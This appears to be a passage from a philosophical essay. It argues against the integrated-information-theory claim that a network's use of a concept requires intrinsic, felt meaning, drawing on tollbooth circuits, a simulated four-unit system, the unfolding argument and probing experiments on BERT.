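The claim that use requires meaning also conflicts with examples that IIT's own supporters give.

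| Case | Carries the information? | Uses it? | Intrinsic meaning, according to IIT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tree's shadow and the time of day | Yes | No | No |
| Brainstem circuits and blood pressure | Yes | Yes | None for the person |
| Alice's cortex and the burning house | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lab-grown brain tissue with no senses or muscles | Little or none about its surroundings | No | Possibly a great deal |

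The brainstem circuits, an example from Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, pass any causal test of use without the person feeling anything.

Tononi and Boly imagine growing brain tissue with the internal organisation of the back of the human cortex. On their view, it might be highly conscious, mostly of space, even if it had no connection to the outside world and could do nothing intelligent. Intrinsic meaning still depends on causes here, because IIT requires the tissue's parts to affect one another, but those effects needn't serve any task or correspond to any concept a researcher could label.

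Albantakis and colleagues describe three circuits that allow a cleaner comparison because all three could do the same task, running a tollbooth by counting coins and opening the gate on the eighth. Each circuit has three on/off units that pass through eight states in the same order. The circuits differ in their wiring and in which pattern of on and off units stands for which count.

An observer who knows the patterns can read the count from any of the three circuits, gaining 3 bits of information if all eight counts are equally common. All three circuits also use the count. If someone sets the units to the pattern for a higher count, the gate opens after fewer coins. Yet Φ is 21.01 ibits for one circuit and 3.64 for another, while the third has a φs of 0 and splits into three small complexes.

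Those figures come from the 2023 formulas. The 2025 revision would give all three circuits a φs of 0, because each has only one possible next state for a given input. So under IIT, the revision changes how much intrinsic meaning the circuits have, although they still count coins in the same way.

### A computer that simulates four units

Insisting that use requires meaning becomes expensive once the network runs on a computer. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied IIT to a small system and to a computer simulating it. The small system, the target, has four on/off units called P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117 units, and Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, explain how it works:

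1. Data registers hold the target's present state.
2. Other registers hold a table of which state follows which.
3. A multiplexer, a component that selects among signals, combines the present state with the table to get the next state.
4. Buffer units hold the result until a clock lets the data registers change.

The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the target, but it goes through the same sequence of states as the target for as long as both run.

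The target forms a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φs of 0 and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Grouping its units into larger components doesn't reproduce the target's structure either. When the researchers chose a target with different rules, its cause-effect structure changed substantially, but the computer's small structures stayed much the same. They argue that a larger computer of this design would break up in the same way, however sophisticated its program.

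The computer does use the information in its registers. If someone overwrites the register that stands for P, the next simulated state changes according to the target's rules.

The comparison predates the 2025 revision, so researchers would need to repeat it with some randomness in the units. Marshall and colleagues propose to do this with a different kind of computer. Nobody has calculated Φ for the chips that run language models, so applying the result to those chips assumes that they have similar bottlenecks.

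Suppose, though, that IIT is right about ordinary computers. If use requires intrinsic meaning, BERT uses no concepts when it runs on one, and no experiment could show otherwise. It wouldn't matter that reversing grammatical number flips nearly every verb, or that He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models by intervening on them.

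Requiring intrinsic meaning makes the definition of use too strict. Removing part of speech from BERT's last layer harms the model far more than removing phrase starts, although probes decode both about equally well. If BERT uses neither because it lacks intrinsic meaning, we need a new word for this difference. The requirement also undermines the original argument against probes, because failing to show use would no longer be a weakness particular to them.

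### The same network on different hardware

IIT applies to a physical machine, and BERT is a computation that many machines can run. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), on assessing AI consciousness, explains that IIT is about "what the physical system can do to itself". *Consciousness* (2014) recommends analysing the real components, such as transistors, of a computer that simulates a brain. The simulated neurons have no causal power of their own, just as a simulated star doesn't bend space around the computer.

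BERT's activation at the gap is therefore not the kind of thing that can have intrinsic meaning. Its 768 numbers are stored in a computer's memory, and the chip typically uses the same circuits to compute each layer.

The conclusion might differ for other kinds of hardware. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an ordinary computer would probably break up into parts, whatever software it ran, but an artificial brain made of silicon could be conscious if it had the right causal structure. Marshall and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to conventional designs, leaving open whether a rich structure could be supported by quantum computers or by neuromorphic ones, which imitate the organisation of a nervous system.

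Suppose two machines run BERT with the same weights and do the same arithmetic, but only one has the physical organisation IIT requires. Every activation is the same on both, so every probe gets the same score and every swap has the same effect on the verb. If use required intrinsic meaning, BERT could start using grammatical number by being moved from one machine to the other, even though it would still choose "opens" in the same way.

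A chip wired like BERT still wouldn't have intrinsic meaning, because signals pass through BERT's layers in only one direction. Albantakis and colleagues point out that a purely feed-forward system always has a φs of 0.

### The unfolding argument

Critics have used this separation of behaviour from consciousness to argue against IIT. They start from the fact that a feed-forward network can reproduce the behaviour of a recurrent network, in which signals return to units they have already passed through.

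Consider a network that reads ones and zeros and reports whether it has seen an odd number of ones. The recurrent version has one memory unit m, which starts at 0 and combines its own value with each new symbol x:

m ← m XOR x

As before, XOR is 1 only if the two values differ. For sequences of three symbols, we can unfold the loop into a chain of separate units:

m₁ = x₁

m₂ = m₁ XOR x₂

m₃ = m₂ XOR x₃

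After reading 1, 0, 1, both networks have gone through the values 1, 1, 0 and answer "even". If someone flips the memory from 1 to 0 after the second symbol, both answer "odd". Both networks therefore use the parity of the running count of ones, although no signal in the chain returns to an earlier unit.

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), a paper by supporters of integrated information theory (IIT), compares a strongly integrated system with a feed-forward one that behaves identically for at least four time steps. It concludes that an unconscious system could act just like a conscious one. An exact pair has also been built from noisy units, with a φ (IIT's measure of integration) of 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the feed-forward chain. Setting the input and reading the output at a fixed delay cannot distinguish the two, however many trials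 are run, but recording one unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 on which it is after about 17 trials.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, draw the opposite lesson:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, based on people's reports of what they experience.
2. Every recurrent system has feed-forward counterparts with the same inputs and outputs.
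3. Only a measurement of their internal workings could distinguish such systems.
4. We can't assume in advance that a measure of brain activity indicates consciousness, because how the brain produces consciousness is what we want to find out.
5. Theories like IIT are therefore false if the feed-forward systems can be conscious, and outside science if their supporters insist that they can't.

In one thought experiment, surgeons replace the part of a brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient would still talk about hearing the rain and pass every hearing test. A supporter of integrated information theory (IIT) would have to say that the patient's experience of sound had changed, although nobody, including the patient, could report a difference.

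Tononi and Boly reply that the argument is circular. If we define consciousness by what a system does, systems that do the same things are equally conscious by definition. They instead define it by what being conscious is like, which each of us knows by introspection. On this approach, researchers test the theory on people and then extend it to other systems. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, adds that first-person experience backs up the reports of healthy adults but would not back up those of the substituted system.

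Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that science can measure pure experience only through reports and brain activity. They also argue that if IIT is right, experience makes no difference to what people report, so we would have no reason to trust the reports its axioms rest on.

The worry about reports is serious, but the restriction on brain measures looks too strict, because scientists often check a measure where they have independent evidence and then apply it where they don't. The equivalence also has limits. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* (2022) notes that unfolded networks tend to behave differently from the originals when someone intervenes on them. In the example above, cutting the recurrent network's loop disrupts its memory at every step, while cutting one link in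 the chain disrupts only that link.

The claim that use requires intrinsic meaning is weakened whichever side of this dispute is right. If the unfolding argument succeeds, we can't use IIT to determine which systems have intrinsic meaning. If the reply succeeds, two systems can do the same things although only one has experiences, so doing those things doesn't require experience.

Using a concept and having felt meaning may still go together in animals. Tononi and Boly cite simulations in which simple creatures evolving in a rich environment tended to develop integrated networks, because these can perform more functions with the same number of units. Doerig and colleagues similarly attribute the brain's recurrent wiring to the need to fit inside a skull. Sophisticated use of information might therefore be some evidence of felt meaning in an octopus but not in a computer.

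### If having a concept means understanding it

A defender could object that "concept" has been used too loosely. A person who has the concept of a plural understands what it is for there to be more than one of something. A tollbooth that counts coins doesn't understand number, and perhaps BERT doesn't either. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi compare their view to John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone correctly answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing what any of the words mean. It would be odd to say that this person is using the concepts the words express.

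This is a reasonable way to use the word. If understanding requires felt meaning, then using a concept requires intrinsic meaning by definition, and the argument's conclusion becomes "a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept with understanding". That is true, but it doesn't answer whether information about number controls the verb, which is what researchers are asking when they change BERT's activations. The original argument seems stronger than it is because "uses a concept" can mean either that the network uses the concept with understanding or that information about the concept controls its output.

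The defender also needs a reason to think that understanding must be felt. We often credit people with understanding because they can apply an idea to new cases, draw the right inferences from it and notice mistakes. We can test a network for these abilities without calculating Φ.

Even if we accept the defender's definition, interventions can still establish causal use, which probes can't, and a network can still represent number in the functional sense. The defender can add that this doesn't establish felt understanding, and many people who reject IIT would agree. The further claim that a network on an ordinary computer has no felt understanding depends on IIT or some other theory of consciousness. Experiments on BERT's activations can't test that claim, because their results would be the same whether or not the machine felt anything.
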